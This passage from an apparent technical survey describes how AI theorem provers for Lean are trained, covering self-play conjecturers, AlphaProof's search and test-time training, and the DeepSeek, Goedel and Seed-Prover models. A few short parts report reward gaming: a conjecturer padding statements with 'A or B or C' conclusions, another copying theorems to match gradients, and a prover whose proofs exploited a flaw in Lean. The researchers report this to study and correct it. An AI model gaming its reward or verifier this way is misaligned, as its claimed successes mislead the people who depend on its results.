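The first hundredfold increase in training data added 13.5 points, and the next eightyfold increase added only 2.5. Choosing better statements made a bigger difference at that stage. When Xin and colleagues compared equal amounts of high-graded and low-graded training data, the high-graded data produced a score 4.5 points higher.

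Hubert and colleagues used bulk translation on a much larger scale for AlphaProof, with a translator built on Google's Gemini model that turned about 1 million informal problems into around 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations matter when somebody wants to know whether the original problem is solved, but they do much less harm in practice problems because a mistranslated statement is still a definite mathematical claim. AlphaProof's training program randomly assigns it to prove or disprove each statement, so it can practise on false statements too. During training, the share of statements that AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove shrank steadily. For a single very hard problem, the system can also generate variants, such as simplifications and generalizations, and practise on those.

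### Dropping what is too easy or too hard

A large collection will contain many statements that are no use to a particular model. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, used a common remedy. Its statements came from public datasets and from textbooks that the company had formalized, including volumes of Graduate Texts in Mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the team tested an earlier version of the model on all the statements and removed those that it proved more than three times or never proved. The team kept statements that the model proved only after reading a summary of its own failed attempts, since these were clearly provable and the model might learn to prove them directly.

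The filter for hard statements can't distinguish false statements from true but difficult ones, so it also discards true statements that the model would prove only once in many attempts. Some of these might have become useful once the model was stronger.

A filtered set of problems also becomes less useful as the model improves. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the share of successful attempts rose from about 50% to nearly 90% in a little over 1,000 training steps. The paper presents this as evidence that the model got as much as it could out of the data. It also means most of the problems had become too easy, and further progress would need new ones.

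### A model that writes problems for another

In self-play for theorem proving, a conjecturer writes new statements as the prover improves. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, trained one language model to do both jobs. They started from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 formal statements translated from ordinary language. One round goes like this:

1. The conjecturer reads a theorem that the prover has already proved, together with the proof and one lemma from it, and writes a related statement.
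2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new statement and at each unproved statement in LeanWorkbook, and Lean checks them.
3. The prover trains on accepted proofs of statements that it proves less than half the time.
4. The conjecturer trains on those of its own statements that the prover proved at least once but in no more than eight of the 32 attempts.

The last step rewards the conjecturer for statements that are hard but provable. Requiring at least one proof excludes false statements, and the limit of eight proofs excludes easy ones. As the prover improves, a statement it used to prove in five of 32 attempts might be proved in 20, so the conjecturer has to write harder statements.

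Difficulty alone is a poor target, because a statement can be hard just by being long and messy. Dong and Ma therefore also require the proof of the new statement to use the lemma that the conjecturer was given, which keeps the statement close to the original theorem. An elegance filter drops the 20% of statements whose proofs are shortest relative to the statement, since a long statement with a short proof is probably needlessly complicated. To preserve variety, the training program gives more weight to statements that resemble the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook, which covers several areas of mathematics.

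The conjectures varied in quality. The conjecturer turned the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², for x between 0 and 1, into 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The new inequality is harder to prove and uses similar techniques, much like a textbook exercise. From the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, the conjecturer produced the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the claim is true, but a person would be unlikely to set it as a problem. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes another system for generating statements, notes that STP's conjectures tended to cluster on particular topics even when the starting theorems varied.

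STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, more than double the previous best of about 13%. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had reached that figure with expert iteration and more than 20,000 CPU-days. They used a different model, so self-play may not account for the whole difference. Dong and Ma made a fairer comparison in a second experiment, using the proof assistant Isabelle. They took two partly trained models and continued training each one separately with self-play and with expert iteration. For both models, self-play proved more statements in the same number of attempts.

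The conjectures gave expert iteration more correct proofs to train on. At one point in the Isabelle run, the model made 2.5 million attempts at the statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000, which left almost nothing to train on. The model proved at least 47% of the conjectures.

LeanWorkbook also contains many statements that cannot be proved. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that only seven were provable. The others were often unprovable because the original problem had left out an assumption. From this sample, Dong and Ma estimate that a perfect prover could prove between 39% and 69% of the dataset.

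### When self-play runs for longer

STP ran for 48 rounds in Lean. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a similar loop for about 200 rounds to see whether it would keep working. They chose 3,323 target problems and tried to solve as many as possible. Their conjecturer reads an unsolved target and writes an easier problem related to it, as a stepping stone. A third model, the Guide, scores the new problem from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the target and for how cleanly it is stated. The conjecturer's reward is:

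```
reward = (1 − s) × Guide's score
```

Here, s is the share of the eight attempts that succeed. The first factor becomes zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A problem that the prover solves in two of eight attempts has a first factor of 0.75. Its reward would be 0.675 with a Guide score of 0.9, and 0.15 with a score of 0.2.

Without the Guide, the conjecturer learned to exploit the difficulty reward. More than 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. It produced more provable problems than the full system did, but the prover solved fewer targets after training on them. The effect on the final result was small. Curves fitted to the two runs level off at 67.1% of targets solved with the Guide and 65.5%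 without it, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Both versions clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning, and the full system's projected ceiling was 7% higher.

The prover can also make the loop fail. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with a method related to GRPO, its answers lost nearly all their variety, so it either always solved a problem or never did. No problem then counted as hard but solvable, and the conjecturer had nothing to learn from. The team switched to a simpler method that trains the prover only on its successes on problems it solves at most half the time.

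Difficulty is also a poor guide to what a problem teaches. Two theorems that the prover solves equally often may exercise quite different skills. The surest way to measure a problem's value is to train a copy of the prover on it and test the copy, but doing that for every problem would take a great deal of computation. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses gradients to estimate the value with less computation. The gradient for a proof determines how a training step changes the model's parameters to make that proof more likely. If the gradients for two proofs point in similar directions, a small training step on one should also help with the other. The conjecturer's reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between the gradient for its new theorem's proof and the gradient for the proof of the theorem it started from. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

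The easiest way to match a theorem's gradient is to copy the theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, many with only the names changed. *CompassPlay* corrected this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. If they share eight of ten distinct tokens, the reward falls by 80%. With this correction, it solved as many of the 3,323 targets as a difficulty reward did in 150 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each method was run only once, so the exact saving is uncertain.

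Researchers have begun to use the same loop for software. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, one model proposes programming tasks, another writes the programs, and a formal verifier checks them.

### How unlimited the supply is

Bailey and colleagues tested whether new statements of the right difficulty are enough by hiding the target problems from the conjecturer and rewarding it for difficulty alone. It wrote many new problems that were hard for the prover but solvable. Training on them helped with the targets no more than ordinary reinforcement learning, which never uses generated problems. When they showed the conjecturer the targets but stopped training it, the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem the conjecturer could write, and fewer and fewer of the new problems were useful.

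The systems that work still depend on people for direction. STP and CompassPlay start from problems that people wrote, and the Guide's standard for relevance is also based on such problems. Bailey and colleagues set its standard for a clean problem by reading the generated problems during a long trial run, identifying flaws, and rewriting the Guide's instructions to penalize them. They expect the hardest targets to require a Guide that learns, because the most helpful stepping stones change as the prover improves.

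Chen and Li propose a way to encourage variety without a human judge. In their network of theorems, two theorems are linked if they would be about equally hard for any prover. They measure a prover's range by counting the theorems it can prove plus those within a few links of them. A prover that can prove a million variations on one sum has a smaller range than one that can prove a million scattered theorems, because the neighbourhoods of the variations overlap. Chen and Li's conjecturer favours theorems that extend this range. The method needs a reliable way to find a theorem's neighbours, which they assume exists. A wide range of theorems could still be of little interest to mathematicians.

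Identifying useful problems also takes computing time. STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and made 241 million proof attempts, about half of them on conjectures. Nobody can judge a statement's difficulty just by reading it, so the prover has to try to prove it. A problem at the edge of the prover's ability may also become too easy after a few more rounds.

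## AlphaProof: tree search trained on its own proofs

The provers trained with GRPO write a whole proof before Lean checks it. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes one tactic at a time, and Lean runs each tactic before AlphaProof continues. An attempt grows into a tree of partial proofs, and a neural network guides the search through it. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, after it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Newer systems have since overtaken it, but its results still matter for the argument about self-improvement because the team tracked its scores on unseen problems through a long period of training.

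### What the network produces

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It reads a goal, together with the facts known at that point, in the same text form that Lean displays to a human user. From this it produces:

- six candidate tactics, picked at random from probabilities that the network computes
- an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs.

The estimate depends on how AlphaProof counts steps. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, and a goal's return is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a goal with a five-tactic proof has a return of −5. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. If one part takes three tactics and the other takes seven, the return is −7 rather than −10. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage the network to split goals into parts of similar difficulty, since dividing the same ten tactics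 evenly would give a return of −5.

### How the search chooses a tactic

The search starts from the theorem and repeats a cycle, called a simulation:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the theorem, the program follows the highest-scoring tactic at each goal until it reaches a goal that it has not explored.
2. **Expansion.** The network proposes six tactics for that goal, and Lean runs them. The program discards those that cause errors and merges those that lead to the same new goal.
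3. **Backpropagation.** The program passes the network's estimate for the goal back up the path and updates the score of every tactic on the way.

The score of a tactic is:

```
score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all tactics at this goal) / (visits to this tactic + 1)
```

Q converts the estimated number of steps into a number no greater than 1. With the settings Hubert and colleagues published, it equals 0.99 to the power of (steps − 1). A tactic that finishes the proof at once has a Q of 1, and one that begins a 30-step proof has a Q of about 0.75. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics the search has rarely tried. P is based on the probability the network assigned to the tactic, and c grows slowly as the search visits the goal more often.

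P matters very little because the program raises the network's probability to the power of 1/200. A tactic with a probability of 0.5 gets a P of 0.997, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.966. The network's probabilities therefore mostly affect which tactics enter the tree, while its estimates of the remaining steps determine which ones the search follows. An untried tactic starts with an estimate 32 steps worse than that of the goal it applies to, so the search tends to follow one line for some distance before going back to try another.

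Six tactics are a tiny sample of the infinitely many possible ones, so the network proposes six more at goals that the search visits often. Under the published settings, a goal gets its second batch only after about 2,150 visits, which short searches never reach.

An ordinary goal needs only one successful tactic, but when a tactic splits the goal, every part needs a proof. The search then works on the unproved part that looks hardest and passes that part's estimate back up the tree. This avoids spending time on the easy parts of a split that will fail anyway.

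AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole proof attempt because it can go back to any earlier goal. By contrast, AlphaZero has to commit to a move in a game and then search again from the new position.

### One goal, from search to training data

The report's first example, that "p and q" implies "q and p", shows the whole process. Mathlib's automatic tactic `tauto` proves it in one step, but suppose the network doesn't propose `tauto`. To keep the example short, suppose also that it proposes three tactics at a time instead of six.

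1. For the original statement, the network proposes `intro h`, `constructor` and `exact h`. Lean rejects `constructor`, because an implication has no halves to split, and `exact h`, because nothing is called h yet. Only `intro h` enters the tree.
2. The search follows `intro h`. Now h is a proof of "p and q", and the goal is "q and p". The network proposes `constructor`, `have h2 := h.left` and `exact h`. Lean rejects `exact h`, which has the pair in the wrong order. `have h2 := h.left` is valid and records p as a separate fact, but the goal stays the same.
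3. Suppose `constructor` scores higher. It splits the goal into q and p. The program makes a separate copy of the state for each part, and in each copy it closes the other part with a private placeholder.
4. For q, the network proposes `exact h.right`, which closes the goal. The search can't stop there, because p is still open. It turns to p, and `exact h.left` closes that too.
5. The program puts the tactics together, and Lean checks the complete proof from the beginning. A further check confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so a leftover placeholder would cause it to fail.

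The proof has four tactics, but its longest branch has three. It gives the network four examples to learn from:

| Goal | Tactic to imitate | Return to predict |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q → q ∧ p | `intro h` | −3 |
| q ∧ p, given h | `constructor` | −2 |
| q, given h | `exact h.right` | −1 |
| p, given h | `exact h.left` | −1 |

Training on these examples makes the network more likely to write the same tactic for a similar goal, and makes its estimates of the number of steps more accurate. Disproofs also provide examples, but failed attempts provide none, as in expert iteration. The search can find proofs that the network would rarely write unaided, and after training on them, the network can find similar proofs with less searching.

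### Three stages of training

A network with random parameters would almost never write a valid tactic, so practice comes last. Hubert and colleagues trained the network in this order:

1. **General text and code.** The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical writing, and went through them roughly 50 times.
2. **Human Lean proofs.** It learned to imitate about 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics from Mathlib, and to estimate how many steps remained. This took only about 10 TPU-days. A TPU is Google's chip for AI, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.
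3. **Reinforcement learning.** The system practised on the 80 million or so machine-translated statements for about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

Translating the statements took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the practice itself.

During practice, a program called the matchmaker chooses each statement and sets the length of the search. It starts with 250 simulations and allows 17% more for each recent failure, up to 16,000. It favours statements that the system has rarely tried or solves only some of the time. After eight attempts without success, a statement's weight in the selection falls to a tenth, and after 12 successes in a row it falls to a thousandth. *Seed-Prover 1.5* removes unsolved statements, but the matchmaker keeps them at a low weight, so they can become useful once the network has improved.

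The results support the claim that a system can improve by practising against a checker. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof throughout this stage on problems outside its training set, and its scores rose steadily from the level it had reached by imitating human proofs. At the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search simulations, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more. The team kept formal proofs of the test problems out of the training data and removed practice problems that were too similar to the test problems. The general web text may still have included informal solutions to old Olympiad problems, but the network was trained on that text before practice began, so it can't easily explain the improvement during practice.

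It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the tree search. When Eric Wieser (2024) announced the system on the Lean community's forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a participant quoted Stanislas Polu, lead author of OpenAI's 2022 paper on expert iteration. Polu had tried hard to make this kind of search work well, but had never convinced himself that it beat expert iteration. He guessed that AlphaProof would work just as well without it. Jason Rute, another participant, replied that an earlier system from Meta had learned much faster with tree search than with expert iteration.

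Google DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's code nor its training data, so outsiders can't easily test its method. Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt the method on a small scale in *NanoProof* and released everything. Their system proved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems within 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. AlphaProof scored 96.3% on the same version of the benchmark with a short search. They consider it an open question whether a small network with tree search can match a large language model given equal compute.

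### Training on variants of one problem

Test-time reinforcement learning lets AlphaProof work up to a problem it can't yet prove by practising on related ones, some of which are within reach:

1. Google's language model Gemini reads the target problem in Lean, along with examples of how to vary a problem, drawn from a collection of 791. It writes simpler versions, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. A separate program adds systematic changes, such as altering one assumption at a time.
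2. Lean rejects variants that are not valid statements. Gemini then writes further variants of the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until the target has hundreds of thousands.
3. A copy of AlphaProof practises on the variants and the target, using the same loop as in the main training.
4. When the copy proves the target, the matchmaker stops assigning that problem and its variants.

For a claim about every positive whole number n, for instance, a variant might cover only even n, or replace n with n².

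Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on MiniF2F and two harder benchmarks. Formal-imo contains 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and the PutnamBench test set contains 189 problems from an undergraduate competition.

| Method | Compute per problem | MiniF2F | Formal-imo | PutnamBench test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
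| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Compared with the 12-hour search, the longest test-time training added 1.9 points on MiniF2F, where little room for improvement remained, 14.6 on formal-imo and 16.7 on PutnamBench. It also used 1,000 times as much compute, which may explain some of the improvement. Between two minutes and 12 hours, search gained about 4.1 points on formal-imo and 4.5 on PutnamBench for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, search alone would have reached about 56% and 53% with 500 TPU-days, two or three points behind test-time training. The gains from search might well have flattened before then, but only a comparison at equal compute could show this.

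The benchmark runs also trained on the variants of many target problems at once, so some of the improvement may have come from training on other problems in the same benchmark.

The formal-imo run used 500 TPU-days per problem, or about 129,000 in total, which is more than all of AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning used. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of 27.5 hours on one of these chips at about $60. At that rate, each problem cost about $26,000, and the main reinforcement learning cost about $4.2 million.

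The improvement varied widely between subjects. On formal-imo, the longest test-time training solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, up from 13.5% with the 12-hour search.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The 2024 IMO was a cleaner test than the benchmarks because its problems were new. Google DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the organizers released the problems. The exam has six problems, worth seven points each. AlphaProof worked on the five non-geometry problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, worked on the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked some of the definitions needed to state such problems.

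People translated the five problems into Lean by hand. Problem 5, in combinatorics, was so awkward to express that the experts had not managed to formalize it by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, the team's automatic translator correctly formalized Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Those three problems required an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for example, required finding all real numbers with a certain property, and the answer was the even integers. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. AlphaProof then ran test-time training on the promising candidates. Each of the three solutions took two to three days.

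The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the proofs under the official rules and gave them full marks. AlphaProof's three solutions earned 21 points, and AlphaGeometry 2 added seven. According to Google DeepMind, the total of 28 was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Only five contestants had solved Problem 6. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

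Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. On the forum where Wieser announced the result, Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system that took three days over a problem could claim a silver medal, since students would have solved far more with that much time. He was more impressed that AlphaProof had to work without being given the answers, and said he would otherwise have strongly criticized the claim. The result is good evidence that the system could find difficult proofs it had not seen, but weak evidence of how it would compare with a student under exam conditions.

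AlphaProof's proofs looked strange. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works on Lean, pointed out that the solution to Problem 2 opens with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The whole argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. The reward barely penalizes such a detour, because it adds only one tactic to the longest branch. Unnecessary steps are common with this kind of search. Kripner and Straka wrote a program that removes redundant tactics, and in a typical training run it could shorten 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

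Counting tactics also favours proofs that do more in each tactic. The supplement to the *Nature* paper includes a two-tactic proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO. The first tactic cites a standard Mathlib inequality between weighted averages. The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for nonlinear inequalities, with the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints. AlphaProof had to find the right Mathlib inequality and hints, and Lean's automation did the remaining algebra.

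### Limits and later systems

Besides the resources needed for training, Hubert and colleagues list as a limitation the days of computation that each hard problem takes, and they call for more efficient methods. They also point out that AlphaProof's successes are in competition mathematics, which draws on a fixed stock of concepts. Researchers often have to invent new concepts, and they leave open whether test-time training would help with that. Buzzard made a similar objection in 2024, saying that a small, well-defined list of techniques was enough for every IMO problem.

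Later systems have done better on competition problems and have moved into research. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of research problems stated in Lean, reports that provers now routinely score above 99% on MiniF2F and that *Aristotle* and a ByteDance system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. When Tsoukalas and colleagues gave AlphaProof's tree search nine open problems that general-purpose language models had solved with Lean's help, it solved none.

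AlphaProof has since become useful for checking formal statements. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* run it on new submissions, and it regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements already in the collection. When it succeeds on a supposedly open problem, it is usually because the Lean statement contains a mistake.

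## Language models trained to write Lean proofs: DeepSeek-Prover and Seed-Prover

Unlike AlphaProof, a second family of provers uses a language model to write a whole proof, or at least a whole lemma, before Lean checks anything. This takes far fewer calls to Lean, and the model can plan the argument before filling in the details. However, the model doesn't receive the goals that Lean would display along the way. If it is wrong about what is left to prove after the third tactic, most of what follows will probably fail. Much of the progress in this family has come from changing how much the model writes between checks.

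### Whole proofs: DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5

DeepSeek's first prover learned by expert iteration on translated competition problems. Its successor, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024), added reinforcement learning with GRPO. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on about 9.6 million examples of Lean code, and picked about 4,500 statements that it proved in some attempts but not others. The model wrote 32 candidate proofs of each statement for Lean to check.

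| Stage of training | MiniF2F, 128 attempts | ProofNet, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the Lean examples | 29.7% | 9.7% |
| After imitating the Lean examples | 50.4% | 15.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 18.2% |

Reinforcement learning added 1.2 points on MiniF2F, or about three problems, while imitation added about 20 points. But Lean contributed more than the table shows, because many of the imitated proofs were the model's own, from earlier rounds of expert iteration. Xin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning made the model more capable, not just more consistent, because the gain persisted when they gave the model more attempts.

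DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 also reuses failed proofs. It cuts a rejected proof off at the first error, adds Lean's display of the current goal as a comment, and has the model continue from there. Combined with a tree search, this raised its best MiniF2F score from 60.2% to 63.5%.

### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

A general-purpose language model can often find the right argument in ordinary language but fail to write it out in Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the work between two models. DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, plans the proof and writes an outline in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the details. A 7-billion-parameter prover then fills in those details. The approach builds on a 2023 method called Draft, Sketch, and Prove.

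Take the first problem of the 1992 IMO. Whole numbers p, q and r satisfy 1 < p < q < r, and (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The task is to show that they must be 2, 4 and 8, or 3, 5 and 15. An outline in this style could look like this:

```lean
theorem triples (p q r : ℤ) (hp : 1 < p) (hq : p < q) (hr : q < r)
    (h : (p - 1) * (q - 1) * (r - 1) ∣ p * q * r - 1) :
    (p = 2 ∧ q = 4 ∧ r = 8) ∨ (p = 3 ∧ q = 5 ∧ r = 15) := by
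  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  have k_lt : k < 4 := by sorry
  have k_gt : 1 < k := by sorry
  have p_lt : p < 4 := by sorry
  sorry
```

The `obtain` line gives the name k to the result of the division, and each `have` line states a subgoal. The outline leaves four gaps:

1. **k < 4.** Since pqr − 1 is less than pqr, k is less than p/(p − 1) × q/(q − 1) × r/(r − 1). The smallest possible values are p = 2, q = 3 and r = 4, so this product is at most 2 × 3/2 × 4/3, which is 4.
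2. **k > 1.** Both sides of the equation are positive, so k is at least 1. If k were 1, multiplying out would give pq + pr + qr = p + q + r, which is impossible for numbers greater than 1.
3. **p < 4.** If p were 4 or more, the product in step 1 would be at most 4/3 × 5/4 × 6/5, which is 2. Then k would be less than 2, contradicting step 2.
4. **The conclusion.** Now p and k can each be only 2 or 3. With p = 2 and k = 3, the equation becomes (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5, so q = 4 and r = 8. With p = 3 and k = 2, it becomes (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11, so q = 5 and r = 15. When p and k are equal, one side of the equation is a multiple of p and the other is not.

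The program turns each gap into a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as extra assumptions. The one for p < 4 would be:

```lean
theorem p_lt (p q r k : ℤ) (hp : 1 < p) (hq : p < q) (hr : q < r)
    (hk : p * q * r - 1 = (p - 1) * (q - 1) * (r - 1) * k)
    (k_lt : k < 4) (k_gt : 1 < k) : p < 4 := by
  sorry
```

The small prover now has to prove a short inequality instead of an olympiad problem. For training, the program also produces a version without the assumptions about k, which is harder because the prover has to rule out k = 1 itself. Once every gap has a proof, the program inserts the proofs into the outline to complete the proof of the original theorem.

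An outline can also be nearly useless. Ren and colleagues print their finished prover's work on this same problem. Its outline has three trivial subgoals, p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, and a fourth that is the entire conclusion. The useful planning is in the informal reasoning before the outline. That reasoning finds that k can only be 1, 2 or 3, and the final Lean proof goes through these cases. The reasoning also contains mistakes. At one point it derives (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47, when the right side should be 20. The plan still works because the left side is at least 72, which rules out both values.

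Results with other models have been mixed. Ji and colleagues tried to get subgoals by prompting alone and had consistently low success rates. Even so, the technique spread, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists Hilbert, Mechanic and *Aristotle* among the systems that use `sorry` to split goals.

### Training on the assembled proofs

The two-model pipeline also produced training data for a single, larger prover with 671 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues selected problems that the small prover couldn't solve directly, but for which it could prove every subgoal. They combined the subgoal proofs into a full proof of each problem and paired it with DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning. This gave them a few hundred examples of an argument followed by its full formalization. They trained the larger prover on these examples and a much larger set of plain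 Lean proofs.

The team then trained the model with GRPO, sampling 32 proofs for each of 256 problems per step. At first the model often wrote proofs that didn't follow its outline, so the team added a penalty for leaving out planned subgoals. This improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

The finished model solved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test problems with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. On PutnamBench, it solved 49 of 658 problems with 1,024 attempts. The paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter version solved 13 others, but those proofs exploited a flaw in Lean described in a later section.

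The model can reason first or write Lean code straight away. With 32 attempts per problem on MiniF2F, reasoning first raised its score from 73.8% to 82.4%, but also raised the average output length from 762 tokens to 6,752. Reasoning was still a better use of tokens than extra attempts. Without it, the model reached only 76.7% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 780,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 216,000 for the 32 attempts with reasoning.

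In the same month, *Kimina-Prover Preview* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) reported similar benefits from reasoning. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 72-billion-parameter model that mixes informal reasoning with Lean code, and it reached 80.7% on MiniF2F with 8,192 attempts. They also found that larger models did clearly better, which researchers had not previously seen in neural provers for formal mathematics.

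It is unclear how much DeepSeek's final training added. DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover had together already solved 90.2% of MiniF2F's validation problems, which the team used for practice, and the finished model solved 91.0%. On these problems, at least, the training mostly combined the existing abilities of both models into one.

### Repairing a proof from Lean's error messages

*Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that its 32-billion-parameter model proved more problems when it could revise failed proofs using Lean's error messages. With 32 attempts per problem, allowing up to two revisions of each attempt raised the model's score from 88.1% to 90.4% on MiniF2F and from 43 to 57 solved problems on PutnamBench.

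Allowing up to five revisions and much longer outputs raised the MiniF2F score to 92.7%. Without revision, the model needed 4,096 attempts to reach 92.2%, and doubling that number brought no further gain. If every attempt ran to its maximum length, the model would use about 4 million tokens per problem with revisions, compared with about 123 million for 4,096 attempts without them. The score dropped considerably when the team left out the error messages, so the benefit doesn't come only from having another try.

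Provers still can't reliably repair broken proofs. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made about 260,000 damaged versions of 39,492 correct proofs, for example by swapping a cited theorem for a similar one. With Lean's messages and one try per proof, the 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover fixed 26.8% of the damaged proofs, and the 8-billion-parameter version fixed 15.5%. Training the smaller version on examples of repairs raised its rate to 34.6%, but nearly all the improvement was on proofs with swapped theorems or tactics. When the error was a wrong line written by a language model, which is closer to the mistakes a prover makes itself, the rate fell from 20.0% to 18.5%.

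Late in training, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved more problems on the first attempt than before but fewer within 32 attempts, because its attempts had become too similar. This matters for any system that learns from its own proofs, since a model with less varied attempts finds fewer new proofs to learn from. The team restored some variety by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the model it had started from.

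### Seed-Prover and its stock of lemmas

A rejected proof often contains correct parts, and ByteDance designed its prover to save them. According to the company's paper *Seed-Prover* (July 2025), the model first writes a series of lemmas, each with its own proof, and then a main proof that cites them. Lean can check each lemma separately, so even a failed attempt can produce proved lemmas for later attempts to use. The program stores these in a pool, along with a record of how hard each one was to prove.

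In training, the model received a reward of 1 for proving the main theorem and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for skipping the lemmas. The prompts sometimes included hints, proved lemmas, failed attempts or Lean's messages, to prepare the model to use such material later. When a problem was too hard, the system generated easier variants to practise on.

Seed-Prover has three settings:

- **Light** makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times. This was enough for a 2022 IMO problem that the model could otherwise solve only with 8,192 attempts.
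- **Medium** also runs a separate light search on each difficult lemma that the main attempt leaves unproved. The final proofs can be more than 1,000 lines long.
- **Heavy** starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days the pool holds thousands of facts, and the program passes a few hundred of the best to the main attempt. The lemmas that were hardest to prove were often the crucial ones.

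Seed-Prover's light setting solved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems, and adding the medium setting brought the total to 331. At the 2025 IMO, ByteDance solved four of the six problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. A separate geometry program solved one of the five.

### Seed-Prover 1.5: checking during the attempt

In the December 2025 version, the model can call on Lean at any point while it works. *Seed-Prover 1.5* criticizes tactic-by-tactic provers for consulting Lean too often and whole-proof models for consulting it too rarely, and settles on one lemma at a time. An attempt goes like this:

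1. The model reads the formal statement, sometimes with an informal proof, and reasons in ordinary language.
2. It can search Mathlib by describing what it needs. The program returns the theorems closest in meaning.
3. It can run Python, for example to test a claim on small numbers.
4. It sends a lemma to Lean. If Lean accepts the lemma, the program caches it, and the model can cite it from then on without writing it out again. If not, the model gets Lean's messages.
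5. The attempt ends when Lean accepts the main theorem, or when the model reaches 28 tool calls or 64,000 tokens.

A complete proof earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −1, even if only the last step is missing. The model gets no separate reward for proving a lemma or running a useful search, so it has to learn from the final result when each tool is worth using.

Over a little more than 1,000 training steps, the model succeeded more often with less work:

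| | Start of training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts on training problems | about 50% | nearly 90% |
| Tool calls per attempt | about 15 | about 10 |
| Tokens per attempt | about 28,000 | about 17,000 |

Part of this saving comes from the higher success rate, since failed attempts tend to continue until they reach a limit. The model may also have partly memorized problems it saw repeatedly, so results on problems used only for testing are better evidence. The team tracked 200 such problems from PutnamBench, and the score on these also kept rising. Later versions of the model solved more of the test problems with fewer Mathlib searches, which suggests it had learned some of the library's contents.

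The average reward for attempts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens rose during training but stayed below zero, which means fewer than half of these long attempts succeeded.

### From an informal proof to a list of lemmas

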